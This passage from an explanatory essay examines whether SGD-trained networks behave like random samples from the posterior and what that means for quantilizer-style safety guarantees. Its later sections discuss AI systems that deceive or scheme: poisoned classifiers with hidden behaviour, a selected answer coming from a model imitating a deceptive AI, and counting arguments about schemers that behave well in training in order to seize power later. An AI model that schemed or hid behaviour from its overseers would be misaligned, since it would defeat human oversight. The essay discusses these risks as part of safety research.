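Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size, sorted the networks by training loss, and compared only networks with similar losses. They acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most of the random networks have higher losses. Selecting the random networks with a low loss adds a round of optimisation. If one in 1,000 of the random networks that fit the training data has a loss as low as SGD's, the selected networks come from a quantilizer whose q is 1,000 times smaller.

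For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used methods that improve the weights by trial and error, such as changing one weight at a time. The resulting networks also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. However, they note that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis, because each new guess depends on the previous ones.

### How the starting weights changed the result

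In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) showed that the similarity depended on an unusual choice of starting weights for SGD. In the networks they studied, multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number, so the predicted class doesn't change. Guess and Check therefore finds the same classifiers equally often whether it draws weights between −1 and 1 or between −0.2 and 0.2.

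SGD, however, depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying the weights in each of five layers by five multiplies the outputs by 3,125. With the usual classification loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(z)), where z is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. This factor is 0.27 at z = 1 but about two billionths at z = 20. With large starting weights, the gradient almost vanishes once the network classifies every example correctly, so SGD hardly improves on the first fit it finds.

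With each method, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When starting weights were between −1 and 1, SGD's average test accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard initialisation, which adjusts the scale of the weights to the size of each layer, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while Guess and Check's barely changed.

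This is strong evidence against an exact match between SGD and the posterior. Changing the scale left the posterior over classifiers the same but raised SGD's accuracy by almost 13 percentage points, so SGD can match the posterior at no more than one of the two scales. SGD and the posterior differed greatly at the scale developers normally use.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by Guess and Check, which already classified every training image correctly. Further training improved nearly all of them, and they ended up about as good as networks trained from ordinary starting weights. Training after the first perfect fit increases the margin (the distance between the training images and the boundary between the classes), as it does in logistic regression. Sampling at random from the perfect fits does not favour larger margins in this way.

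Longer training doesn't account for the whole difference. After a single pass through the data, the networks trained with SGD had about the same range of losses as the random ones, but they still had higher average test accuracy than random networks with similar losses.

### Width and depth

Wider networks usually generalise better when trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues reported that Guess and Check also improves with width, but Peleg and Hein traced this to how Chiang and colleagues rescaled the loss. The rescaling divided each network's output by the product of its layers' norms, where a norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights. This norm can be large even if a layer doesn't magnify its input. A layer that passes on four numbers unchanged has a norm of 2, and one that passes on 100 numbers unchanged has a norm of 10. Wide networks therefore tend to have a higher rescaled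 loss, so selecting those with a low rescaled loss may pick out unusually good networks.

Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change as the input changes. Among networks with similar losses, wider ones were then less accurate rather than more accurate. Because the choice of scale could reverse the conclusion, they based their main results on the average accuracy of all the networks that fit the data.

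The tests covered three kinds of network, on up to 32 images from MNIST and up to 24 from CIFAR-10. SGD improved with width in every case. Guess and Check and P(S) stayed about the same, except that Guess and Check improved slightly for the narrowest LeNet networks on CIFAR-10. The benefit of width in these tests therefore came from SGD and not from the posterior.

Depth had a different effect. Guess and Check did worse with more layers, and SGD did either worse or no better. P(S) also fell, which suggests that deeper random networks compute more complex functions. Peleg and Hein attribute the trend to the architecture because both methods followed it. They expect deeper networks to do well with enough data, but couldn't test this with Guess and Check because the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially with the number of training examples.

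### Counting networks with the Wang–Landau method

Blind guessing would take around 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts to correctly classify all 600 images in a ten-class dataset. Physicists face a similar problem when they count how many states of a material have a very rare energy. In 2001, Wang and Landau introduced an algorithm that estimates these counts without waiting for rare states to turn up by chance.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used it to count networks by their accuracy. They allowed each weight to be only +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings, a number with 22,866 digits. Write g(A, Q) for the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm starts by estimating that every g(A, Q) is equal, then repeats these steps:

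1. Flip a few weights at random, typically between three and nine, and measure the new accuracies.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, go back to the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which makes the algorithm less likely to return to that pair.
4. Once the algorithm has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue.

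For example, one pair of accuracies might have a million times as many networks as another. An ordinary random walk would spend about one step in a million at the rare pair. But if the estimates of g are correct, the algorithm accepts a move from the rare pair to the common one only once in a million attempts, so it spends equal time at both. Equal visits therefore suggest that the estimates are right. Pakman and colleagues started with log f = 1, halved it at each stage, and stopped when it reached 2⁻¹⁷. The longest run took 645 hours.

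Random sampling would almost always give the test accuracy Q with the highest count among perfect fits. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with the result of gradient training on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They trained the networks using Adam with BinaryConnect, a method for training networks with binary weights. The table gives test accuracy for the smallest network on MNIST.

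| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch training | Minibatch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The gap between random sampling and full-batch training falls from 30.2 points to 13.5, and the gap between random sampling and minibatch training falls from 27.4 to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the volume hypothesis becomes more accurate with more data, and that this explains why earlier studies disagreed.

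The trend is less clear than the first and last rows suggest. Pakman and colleagues tested three networks on each of the two datasets, and in all six cases both gaps were much smaller with 300 images than with 30. But between 300 and 600 images, the gap to minibatch training grew in three of the six. Measuring the gap as a ratio of errors also changes the result on MNIST, where random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. By this measure, the advantage of full-batch training grew for all three networks on MNIST and shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

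Full-batch training beat minibatch training in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so minibatch noise can't explain why gradient training did better than random sampling. This fits Geiping and colleagues' finding that full-batch training can match SGD.

The counts also fall steeply on either side of the most common accuracy, and more steeply with more data. With 600 images, a random perfect fit would therefore almost never be as accurate as the network from full-batch training. Pakman and colleagues see this narrowing as a sign that volume matters more as data accumulates. But it also means that as long as a gap remains between the accuracy of gradient-trained networks and the most common accuracy, gradient training finds networks that are extremely rare in the posterior.

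### When random networks do better than SGD

In physics, the entropy of a set of states is the logarithm of their number, or of the volume they fill. In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of networks with each combination of training loss and test performance on four tasks. Their method combines a variant of Wang–Landau with techniques for simulating molecules, and can handle larger training sets than Guess and Check. At low training loss, the networks that filled the most volume generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD.

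Zhang, one of the researchers, had found signs of this in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), which used a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. The most common networks with zero training error had very high test accuracy, and their accuracy rose with depth. But Peleg and Hein found that depth made random networks worse, so the effect of depth seems to depend on the task or the amount of data.

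The results on width are easier to reconcile. Yang and colleagues found that the high-entropy advantage was larger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues reported that it disappeared in one task when the network was wide enough. Both results would be expected if width helps SGD more than it helps random sampling, as Peleg and Hein found.

Pakman and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the amount of training data. That is plausible, but the studies also used different tasks, sampling methods and kinds of weights. In Pakman and colleagues' own experiments, random sampling never catches up with training.

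Random sampling has its clearest advantage in grokking, where a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) compares this to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its atoms to settle into a crystal. In this analogy, gradient training cools the weights so quickly that they get stuck in solutions that don't generalise, although solutions that do generalise fill more volume. A training method based on Wang–Landau sampling avoided the delay.

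Trained and sampled networks can also differ when they do equally well on the original test. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) took networks that had learned modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) and made them memorise new, noisy data. Afterwards, networks sampled for high entropy still got about 95% of the original test right, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%. The posterior claim is about whole functions, so comparing average test accuracy can miss these differences.

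### Why a typical fit can generalise

As Madhow and Wang (2026) describe in *Deep lifts*, Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved that random sampling works for networks whose weights can take only a limited number of values, k, assuming that a small network can compute the target function exactly. A simplified version of the argument counts how many large networks contain a copy of the small one.

Let the small network have w units per layer and the large one W units in each of D layers. Copy the small network into the first w units of each layer. Then set every connection from these units to the other units to zero, along with the other units' biases. The other units now always output zero, so the weights on their outgoing connections can take any value without affecting the result. Of the roughly W² weights in each layer, only the wW that lead out of the copied units have to take particular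 values. Ignoring biases and the first and last layers, a random network therefore computes the target function with probability at least

p = k^(−wWD)

P(S) is at least p, because the target function fits all the training data. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). On average over training sets, the share of such networks among the perfect fits is therefore at most exp(−εn)/p. This becomes small once n is somewhat larger than

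wWD · log k / ε

For example, let w = 10, W = 1,000, D = 5 and k = 2. The large network has about five million weights, but only 50,000 of them have to take particular values. Random sampling needs about 350,000 examples for an error of at most 10%. If all the weights had to take particular values, the same calculation would give 35 million.

So a network can have far more weights than training examples and still have mostly good fits. But the required number of examples grows with W, so the bound doesn't explain why wider networks do better. The bound is also only an upper limit, and the number of examples actually needed may be much lower.

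Madhow and Wang extend the result to weights that vary continuously, where an exact copy of the small network would have zero volume. They allow each copied weight to vary slightly, which works if small changes to the small network's weights barely affect its output. Up to logarithmic factors, the error is then at most about wdWD/n, where d is the small network's depth.

They also allow a fixed fraction of training labels to be wrong, but the bound on the error is then at least about W times that fraction. With a width of 1,000, the bound is useful only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. Mingard and colleagues' estimated posterior still generalised well with 20% random labels, so random fits can do so with much more label noise than this proof covers.

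All these results require the target to be simple for the network. Most networks that fit 600 randomly labelled images would do no better than chance on new random labels, however large the volume they fill. For this reason, Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis isn't a fundamental explanation. Whether a network generalises depends on the target function as well as the weights. Solutions that generalise fill a large volume when random networks favour simple functions and the target is simple.

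### When random sampling provably fails

Random sampling also provably generalises poorly in some cases. Matrix factorisation fills in the missing entries of a table by writing the table as a product of several matrices. The depth is the number of matrices and the width is their inner size. Theorists proved in 2025 that Guess and Check generalises well when the depth is large relative to the width, but poorly when the width is large relative to the depth, a setting where gradient descent does better.

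A small table shows why. Its first row is 1, 2 and its second row is 3 and a missing number. If the second row is a multiple of the first, the missing number is 6. The rows of a product of many random matrices tend to be nearly multiples of each other, because repeated multiplication stretches one direction far more than the others. In a product of a few very wide matrices, however, each entry is a sum of many random terms, and the entries are nearly independent. Keeping only the products that match the three known numbers then gives almost no information about the fourth.

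This failure may not carry over to images, because a wide random network gives correlated outputs for similar images, so the label of one image gives information about the labels of others. The Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used relies on these correlations. Still, the proof rules out the volume hypothesis as a general law of overparameterised models.

### Measuring the volume around a solution

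Another approach is to train a network and measure the volume of the low-loss region, or basin, around its weights. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) started from the trained weights and moved in a random direction until the training loss exceeded a threshold, usually 0.1. They repeated this for 500 directions per network. The volume of the basin is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions, where r is the distance moved and N is the number of weights.

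The power N makes the estimate very sensitive to the longest distance. With 1,000 weights, a direction that reaches 2% further than another contributes about 400 million times as much. A rare flat direction can therefore make a small basin look large, and the estimate usually rises as researchers try more directions. The method also misses any part of the basin that a straight line from the centre can't reach. Fan and colleagues argue that the comparisons are still reliable because the basins differ in volume by even larger factors.

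Because layers can be rescaled, the true volume of a basin is infinite in many networks. According to Fan and colleagues, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) avoid this by weighting the volume by the probability density of the initial weights. This gives the probability that random initial weights land in the basin, which is the base probability a quantilizer uses. Scherlis and Belrose also improved the choice of directions.

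These methods can compare ordinary solutions with deliberately bad ones. To produce a bad solution, researchers train a network on the usual data plus some wrongly labelled examples, often called poisoned data. The network still fits the usual data but generalises badly. The 2020 work on visualising generalisation found that such networks have much smaller basins than normal ones, as did Scherlis and Belrose. Fan and colleagues found the same for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where adding poisoned examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to shrink the basin noticeably, with a few exceptions on CIFAR-10.

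So bad solutions of this kind are also rare, which helps explain why ordinary training doesn't find them. The opposite comparison is less favourable to the idea that large basins generalise well. Fan and colleagues took networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images and measured the size of their basins using the loss on just 60 images. These basins were much smaller than those of networks trained on the 60 images alone, but the networks with smaller basins got 97.7% of test images right, compared with 67.5% for the others.

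With little data, the largest basins researchers found belonged to mediocre solutions. More data shrinks every basin, but it shrinks the mediocre ones faster, so better solutions eventually have the largest basins. For a simple network on MNIST, Fan and colleagues found that the longest distance r is proportional to the training set size to the power −0.18, so ten times as much data reduces r by about a third. In a network with 1,000 weights, that would reduce the volume by a factor of more than 10¹⁸⁰.

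Many small basins can together have more volume than one large basin, so the volume of a single basin doesn't establish the total volume of good solutions. Pakman and colleagues count every network with a given accuracy, while Fan and colleagues measure basins one at a time. When Fan and colleagues extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 passes to 5,000, the training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and the basin shrank. The glass study, however, found that generalising solutions fill more volume in grokking. Both results can hold if there are many generalising solutions, each with a small basin, but basin measurements alone can't confirm this.

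The shrinking basin is also hard to explain if training just tends towards the largest basin nearby. Fan and colleagues suggest that training finds large basins first because they are easier to find, but this doesn't explain why it later leaves them. Their experiments used AdamW, whose default settings include a penalty on large weights, and this penalty could explain the move to a smaller basin.

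### How much of SGD's success random sampling explains

Random sampling accounts for a large share of generalisation, and the share rises with the amount of data. In Pakman and colleagues' smallest network on MNIST, random sampling with 30 images achieved 38% of full-batch training's improvement over chance (10% accuracy). With 600 images, it achieved 83%. The rest of the improvement depends on gradient training. In tests where researchers could isolate the source of this remainder, it came from the size of the starting weights and the growth of the margin rather than from random noise.

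Comparing the studies suggests that random sampling overtakes SGD as the training set grows. Random sampling did much worse than SGD with 16 images and somewhat worse with 600. With 10,000 images, Mingard and colleagues' estimated posterior had slightly lower error than SGD, and Yang and colleagues also found that high-entropy networks did better. But the studies used different methods. Guess and Check samples ordinary weights exactly, Pakman and colleagues counted binary weights, and Mingard and colleagues assumed infinite width. Nobody has tested the same network on training sets ranging from a few dozen examples to thousands, so it isn't clear how much of the pattern comes from the amount of data and how much from the methods.

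The direct comparisons by Peleg and Hein and by Pakman and colleagues use at most 600 training images, 1% of MNIST. Pakman and colleagues' networks have at most about 150,000 weights, while large language models have billions and train on trillions of words. Random guessing has worked with large models only near weights that training had already found. Researchers can randomly perturb a pretrained model many times, keep the versions that score best on a task and take a vote among their answers. This method is competitive with standard fine-tuning, which shows that good solutions are common near the pretrained model, but not that they are common among all the weights that would fit its training data.

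## Whether the quantilizer guarantee carries over to trained networks

We saw earlier that if SGD samples exactly from the posterior, the trained network is a draw from a quantilizer with q = P(S). Training can then raise the average of any non-negative cost by a factor of at most 1/P(S), so the guarantee is weaker when P(S) is smaller.

### How small P(S) is

P(S) is the chance that a random network gets the first training example right, times the chance that a network that got the first one right also gets the second one right, and so on. If one of these chances is c, that example adds log₂(1/c) bits to log₂(1/P(S)). The first yes-or-no label adds about one bit, because a random network has about an even chance of getting it right. Later labels usually add less, because most of the networks that fit the earlier examples also predict the later ones correctly.

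Suppose that encoding 10,000 labels takes 0.1 bit per label on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of getting the next label right. P(S) is then 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301), so the guarantee allows the average cost to grow by a factor of 10^301.

For the same training set, with these numbers and δ = 0.05, the PAC-Bayes bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used limits the average error to 6.8%. That bound uses the logarithm of 1/P(S) divided by the number of examples, while the quantilizer's safety guarantee uses 1/P(S) itself. Each new example can only remove networks from the set that fits, so 1/P(S) never falls as the training set grows. More data can therefore improve the accuracy guarantee while weakening the safety guarantee.

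Researchers usually estimate P(S) to calculate accuracy bounds. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) does this with the Gaussian process approximation. For networks with binary weights, the counts that Pakman and colleagues estimated would give P(S) more directly, as the number of weight settings with perfect training accuracy divided by the total number of settings.

A language model never predicts its training text perfectly, so q has to be the probability that random weights do as well as the trained network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated a related probability for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. This is the chance that random initial weights land in the region around the trained weights where the network's predictions stay almost the same. They found it to be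 about one in 10^(360 million), or about 39 bits per weight.

The true q could be much larger than this, because it also includes every other network that does as well, and because Scherlis and Belrose's method tends to underestimate volumes. But a calculation with the smoother posterior also gives enormous numbers. With that posterior, a network's density ratio is the probability it gives to the whole training text, divided by the average probability that random networks give to the same text. That average equals the product of the probabilities a Bayesian learner would give to each word while reading the text from start to finish. If the learner's predictions were worse than the final network's by an average of 0.1 bits per word over a trillion words, the density ratio would be 2^(100 billion).

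### Which harms the bound covers

Let h be the fraction of random networks that are harmful, where harm is scored as 1 for those networks and 0 for all others. The guarantee is then that SGD produces a harmful network with probability at most h/P(S). If h is at least P(S), this limit is 1 or more and gives no protection. With a P(S) of 10^(−301), guaranteeing a risk below one in a million would require h to be below 10^(−307), which nobody could establish by testing random networks.

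The risk can be low even when the bound is useless. The exact risk under the posterior is the fraction of random networks that are harmful and fit the data, divided by P(S). The bound is looser because h also counts harmful networks that don't fit the data.

The bound is much stronger for harms that would show up in the training data. A network that is wrong on more than 10% of ordinary inputs fits 10,000 random examples with probability at most 0.9^10,000, or about 10^(−458). Dividing by P(S) multiplies this by 10^301, which gives about 10^(−157). For error rates below about 6.7%, the same calculation gives a bound above 1, which rules nothing out. The guarantee therefore gives excellent protection against failures that a developer could find with a hundred test inputs, but it doesn't protect against a network that behaves well on ordinary inputs and dangerously in a rare situation.

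For rare situations, comparing harmful and harmless networks directly is more useful, because P(S) then cancels out. If random weights are 2^50 times as likely to produce a harmless network that fits the data as a harmful one that does, the posterior risk is about one in 10^15.

Scherlis and Belrose made a comparison of this kind between a normal and a poisoned image classifier. Using only training images on which the two networks behaved alike, they could detect that the poisoned network's region was smaller. For much of training, though, it was larger, and it became smaller only after about 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect hidden behaviour. But the volume of the region around one network doesn't measure how common networks with the same flaw are, and a flaw that affects only a few inputs might hardly change that volume.

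### What a million runs leave open

The guarantee also requires SGD to match the posterior on rare functions, which Mingard and colleagues could not check with a million runs. A harmful network that SGD produces once in ten million runs would probably have gone unnoticed, however high its density ratio. A risk that small might be acceptable, but those runs were of small image classifiers. Developers train a large model only once or a few times, so they can't measure its risk this way.

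Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample from the posterior. They find it more reasonable that SGD lands in each low-loss region with probability proportional to the region's base probability, but doesn't follow the posterior within the region. This would be enough for the guarantee if all the weights in a region give networks that behave alike, because harm depends on what a network does and not on its exact weights.

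They also suggest a test that could work for rare behaviours. Researchers could estimate the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, instead of repeating training many times. This volume, weighted by the initial distribution, is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour. Researchers could then compare it with the behaviour's posterior probability, even if both were too small to estimate by sampling.

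### Random networks that maximise

Even if SGD sampled networks exactly from the posterior, only the choice of network would be soft. Suppose a developer trains a network to choose among the 200 restaurants in the earlier example, and 1,000 networks fit the training data. Each network predicts a score for every restaurant and always picks the highest, but their predictions differ slightly. SGD picks one of them at random. Whichever it picks, the network is a maximiser, and it is 200 times as likely to choose its top-scoring restaurant as a random choice would be.

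The cap on networks does imply a cap on actions, but a weak one. Write π(a|θ) for the probability that a network with weights θ takes action a. Averaging over all the networks that training might produce gives

Σ Q(θ)·π(a|θ) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(θ)·π(a|θ)

So on average over training runs, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is for an untrained network. But the base distribution is the behaviour of untrained networks, which isn't a model of sensible behaviour, and 1/q is extremely large.

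Another difference is that a quantilizer over actions makes a new random choice at every decision, whereas SGD chooses a network once. If 1% of the networks that fit are harmful, the developer has a 1% chance of getting a network that may cause harm at every opportunity. A quantilizer that causes harm in 1% of its decisions does the same average harm per decision, but its failures are spread out, so people have a better chance of noticing the problem early.

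Developers can get a much stronger guarantee by limiting how they select a trained model's outputs. If they sample 16 answers and keep the best, no answer becomes more than 16 times as likely as it was in a single sample. A harmful answer that the model gives once in a million times would appear at most 16 times in a million. A KL penalty is less reliable because it limits only an average. With a KL divergence of 1, the probability of the same harmful answer could rise to about 9.5%.

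These methods need a base model whose outputs are already fairly safe. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human text, with a prompt that asks for the plan of a good and capable person. The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to such a model. With mild selection, the result is about as safe as a person but not much more capable. With strong selection, the highest-scoring answer might come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant scientist. Strong selection also requires many samples, about a million to pick from the top millionth.

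One commenter on the post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search for the best action from scratch, not safer than the model they sample from. Another said that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit. Strictly, the guarantee only requires the base distribution's average cost to be finite, but nobody can measure that average reliably if a single rare output could be catastrophic.

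Selecting outputs softly also can't fix a model that is itself a maximiser. If the model gives the same answer every time, all 16 samples are identical, so keeping the best one has no effect.

### Does gradient descent exploit a proxy more than sampling does?

The quantilizer model treats optimisation as sampling until the score is high enough. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether gradient descent does more damage than sampling for the same score. In one of his examples, an AI system designs rockets and a person has to approve the design. If the system samples designs that meet a written specification until the person approves one, approval remains a fairly independent check. If the system instead improves its designs step by step against an accurate model of the person's approval, it may find designs that the person approves but that aren't good.

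Garrabrant proposed an experiment that uses a true function and an imperfect proxy for it. The experimenter chooses many random points, moves a copy of each uphill on the proxy by gradient ascent, and compares moved and unmoved points that have the same proxy score. If the moved points have lower true scores, gradient ascent exploits the proxy more than sampling does.

Two researchers posted results from small networks, each with three hidden layers of ten units. They made the true function by training a network on 1,023 random points, because freshly initialised networks were so smooth that the proxy learned them too easily. The proxy was a network of the same kind, fitted to the true function at only 50 points. They sampled a million random points, took 50 steps of gradient ascent from each, and repeated the experiment ten times. At the same proxy score, the points from gradient ascent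 fairly consistently had lower true scores than the random points.

The result reversed when the researchers fitted the proxy's gradients, instead of its values, to those of the true function at the sampled points, and gradient ascent did significantly better than random sampling. A likely reason is that a proxy can have roughly the right values but the wrong slopes, and gradient ascent follows the slopes. As a check, the researchers replaced gradient ascent with picking the best of 100 random points. At equal proxy scores, this gave the same true scores as random sampling, as expected.

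Gradient ascent could end at flaws in a proxy far more often than sampling does. Suppose a proxy score of 10 can come either from a real improvement, which 1% of all points have, or from a flaw in the proxy, which affects 0.01%. Sampling until the score reaches 10 finds a flaw about 1% of the time. The result of gradient ascent depends instead on how many starting points lead uphill to each kind of point. If 40% lead to flaws and 10% to real improvements, then 80% of the runs that reach 10 end at a flaw. That makes flaws 8,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, whereas a quantilizer sampling from the points that score 10 could make them at most 99 times as likely. With different slopes, gradient ascent could instead avoid the flaws.

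The posted experiment optimised the inputs of a fixed network, not the weights of a network in training. The equivalent test for weights compares SGD with random sampling at equal training loss, and the results are mixed. Peleg and Hein found that networks trained with SGD generalised better than randomly sampled networks with similar losses, while Yang and colleagues found the opposite on larger training sets. In both studies, the training labels were a good guide to the right answers.

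The test with incorrect labels is closer to Garrabrant's question. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the training loss became a flawed proxy. Networks from SGD and from the estimated posterior both fitted all the labels, but SGD's test error was more than twice as high. This is evidence that SGD can exploit a flawed proxy more than sampling does, although the posterior estimate assumed infinitely wide networks. One of the researchers who posted the original experiment later said its result was hard to reconcile with the close match between SGD and the posterior on clean data. Both results can be right if the gap between SGD and the posterior depends on how the proxy fails.

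### Pretrained models as the base distribution

The guarantee is weak for training from scratch because useful networks are very rare among random ones. They may be much more common near a network that has already learned a lot. Gan and Isola (2026) tested this in *Neural Thickets* on language models that had completed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

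Their method, RandOpt, adds random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model. It creates 5,000 versions, scores each on 200 examples of a task, keeps the best 50, and answers each new question by a vote over their outputs. It uses no gradients. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given result, RandOpt raised the accuracy of one model with 7 billion weights from 64.8% to 85.0%. Two standard reinforcement learning methods reached about 69% with the same training computation. On a chemistry task, however, the better of the two reached 51.0% and RandOpt 43.0%.

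Much of the advantage on Countdown came from voting. When Gan and Isola also let the models produced by the standard methods vote over 50 answers, those models' accuracy rose to about 79%. Some of the gains also came from formatting. On a set of school mathematics problems, Gan and Isola attributed 19.0 percentage points of another model's final accuracy to fixing the format of correct answers and 12.3 points to solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

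Random versions of large models often did at least as well as the original. With 32 billion weights, 64% did so on the school problems and 60% on Countdown. With 0.5 billion weights, the shares were 0% and 8%. The method needed pretraining and achieved almost nothing when it started from random weights.

Keeping 50 of 5,000 versions gives q = 1%. If a fraction h of all possible versions is harmful, the 5,000 samples contain 5,000h harmful versions on average, and at worst RandOpt keeps them all. A random member of the final 50 therefore has at most a 100h chance of being harmful. Voting can reduce the risk further. If h is 0.1%, five of the 5,000 versions are harmful on average, and the chance of more than 25, enough for a majority of the final 50, is less than one in ten billion.

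The table compares the caps on the density ratio in different settings.

| Selection | Base distribution | q | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A posterior draw that fits 10,000 labels at 0.1 bit each | Random initial weights | 10^(−301) | 10^301 |
| One of the best 50 of 5,000 versions | Pretrained weights plus noise | 1% | 100 |
| Best of 16 answers | A trained model's answers | 6% | 16 |

The cap of 100 is useful only if the noisy versions are harmless on average, and testing the original model isn't enough to show this. Gan and Isola found that versions that were better at one task tended to be worse at others, so random noise could also damage behaviour that the task score doesn't measure, such as a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Any such damage adds to the base distribution's average harm, which selection can multiply by up to 100. The cap also doesn't protect against flaws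 that pretraining introduced, since nearly all the noisy versions may share them.

The noise may not need to be in the weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains from noise in the weights, then tried leaving the model unchanged and adding random numbers to the scores from which it picks its next word. Each version used a fixed set of these numbers, which made some words more likely than others. They tried 1,000 sets, kept the best 50 and took a vote. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of versions with noise in the weights. Voting over ordinary random answers, without selection, reached 77.7%.

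Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from varied answers, selection and voting, and don't require specialised networks near the pretrained weights, though they don't rule out that such networks exist. In their explanation, a small change to the weights acts mainly by shifting the scores of the next words. A simple linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of the resulting changes in word choice at the noise level they used, 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured how common good versions are at a noise level of 0.005, so the approximation explains their result much less well.

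The simpler method looks safer. Keeping 50 of 1,000 gives a q of 5% and a cap of 20, and the base distribution is a familiar model with slightly odd word preferences. But gentle selection doesn't prevent easy forms of cheating. On the chemistry task, which asks for the type of a reaction, random word preferences gave higher accuracy than noise in the weights, but partly by naming the most common type more often. When Dufour and colleagues gave every type equal weight, random word preferences scored lower, at 26.7% against 29.7% for noise in the weights. Guessing the most common answer is ordinary behaviour under the base distribution, so a cap of 20 does little to limit it.

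Another follow-up, Lžičař's *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, questions how easy the specialised networks are to find. It restricted the search to a few directions in weight space and kept the total number of evaluations the same. On four sets of Countdown problems, some restricted searches did better than the full search on two sets and worse on the other two. The ranking also depended on the rule for selecting the final versions.

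Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training a pretrained model on a narrower task, might have a similar guarantee. Its q would be the share of nearby networks that do as well as the fine-tuned one. This share could be far larger than P(S) for training from scratch, especially if the task needs only small changes. However, the guarantee depends on gradient-based fine-tuning picking nearby networks in proportion to how common they are, which Gan and Isola didn't test.

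### Counting arguments about scheming

The same questions about the base distribution arise in a dispute about which goals training will give advanced AI systems. A schemer is a system that behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for expecting schemers. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give a capable system a reason to scheme, since power is useful for almost any goal, while only a narrow range of goals would lead a system to do well in training without scheming. Schemers therefore seem to outnumber the other possible systems that do well, so training may be more likely to produce one.

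Carlsmith didn't treat this as a proof. He gave more weight to a looser version, in which the large number of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously unless we know that training disfavours it. Overall, he estimated about a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce schemers if the systems were sophisticated enough to scheme.

Belrose and Pope replied that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise. In their addition example, the tables of answers that fit the training data but fail elsewhere far outnumber the ones that generalise, yet real networks learn to add. They concluded that counting possibilities and treating them as equally likely gives no evidence about what training will produce. The result of such a count also depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and there is no obviously correct way to do this for goals.

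Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, answered that their example counts functions, when a counting argument should count the settings of the weights, or the programs, that produce them. Simple functions correspond to far more of these settings than complex ones do, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalise. On this view, the failure of the function count doesn't discredit counting settings, and the question is whether schemers are common among the weight settings that fit the training data.

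This makes the dispute a question about the posterior. The answer depends on both the number of possible goals and the probability that random weights produce each one.

For instance, suppose there are 2^40 goals that could motivate scheming, and that each takes 40 bits to specify. Their total weight is 2^40 × 2^(−40) = 1, so their number exactly offsets the low weight of each. If the ability to reason about training takes another 10 bits, the total weight of schemers is 2^(−10). If the intended goal takes 30 bits, schemers are about a million times as common. But if reasoning about training takes 25 bits and the intended goal takes only 5, perhaps because the network already represents what people want, the intended goal is about a million times as common. The number of scheming goals is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which outcome is more common, and nobody has measured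 how many bits are needed.

Small changes in the base distribution can matter too. In the small networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, weakening the bias towards simple functions let complex ones dominate. This suggests that Hubinger's correction could favour either side, depending on the details of the network, though it doesn't show whether schemers are common.

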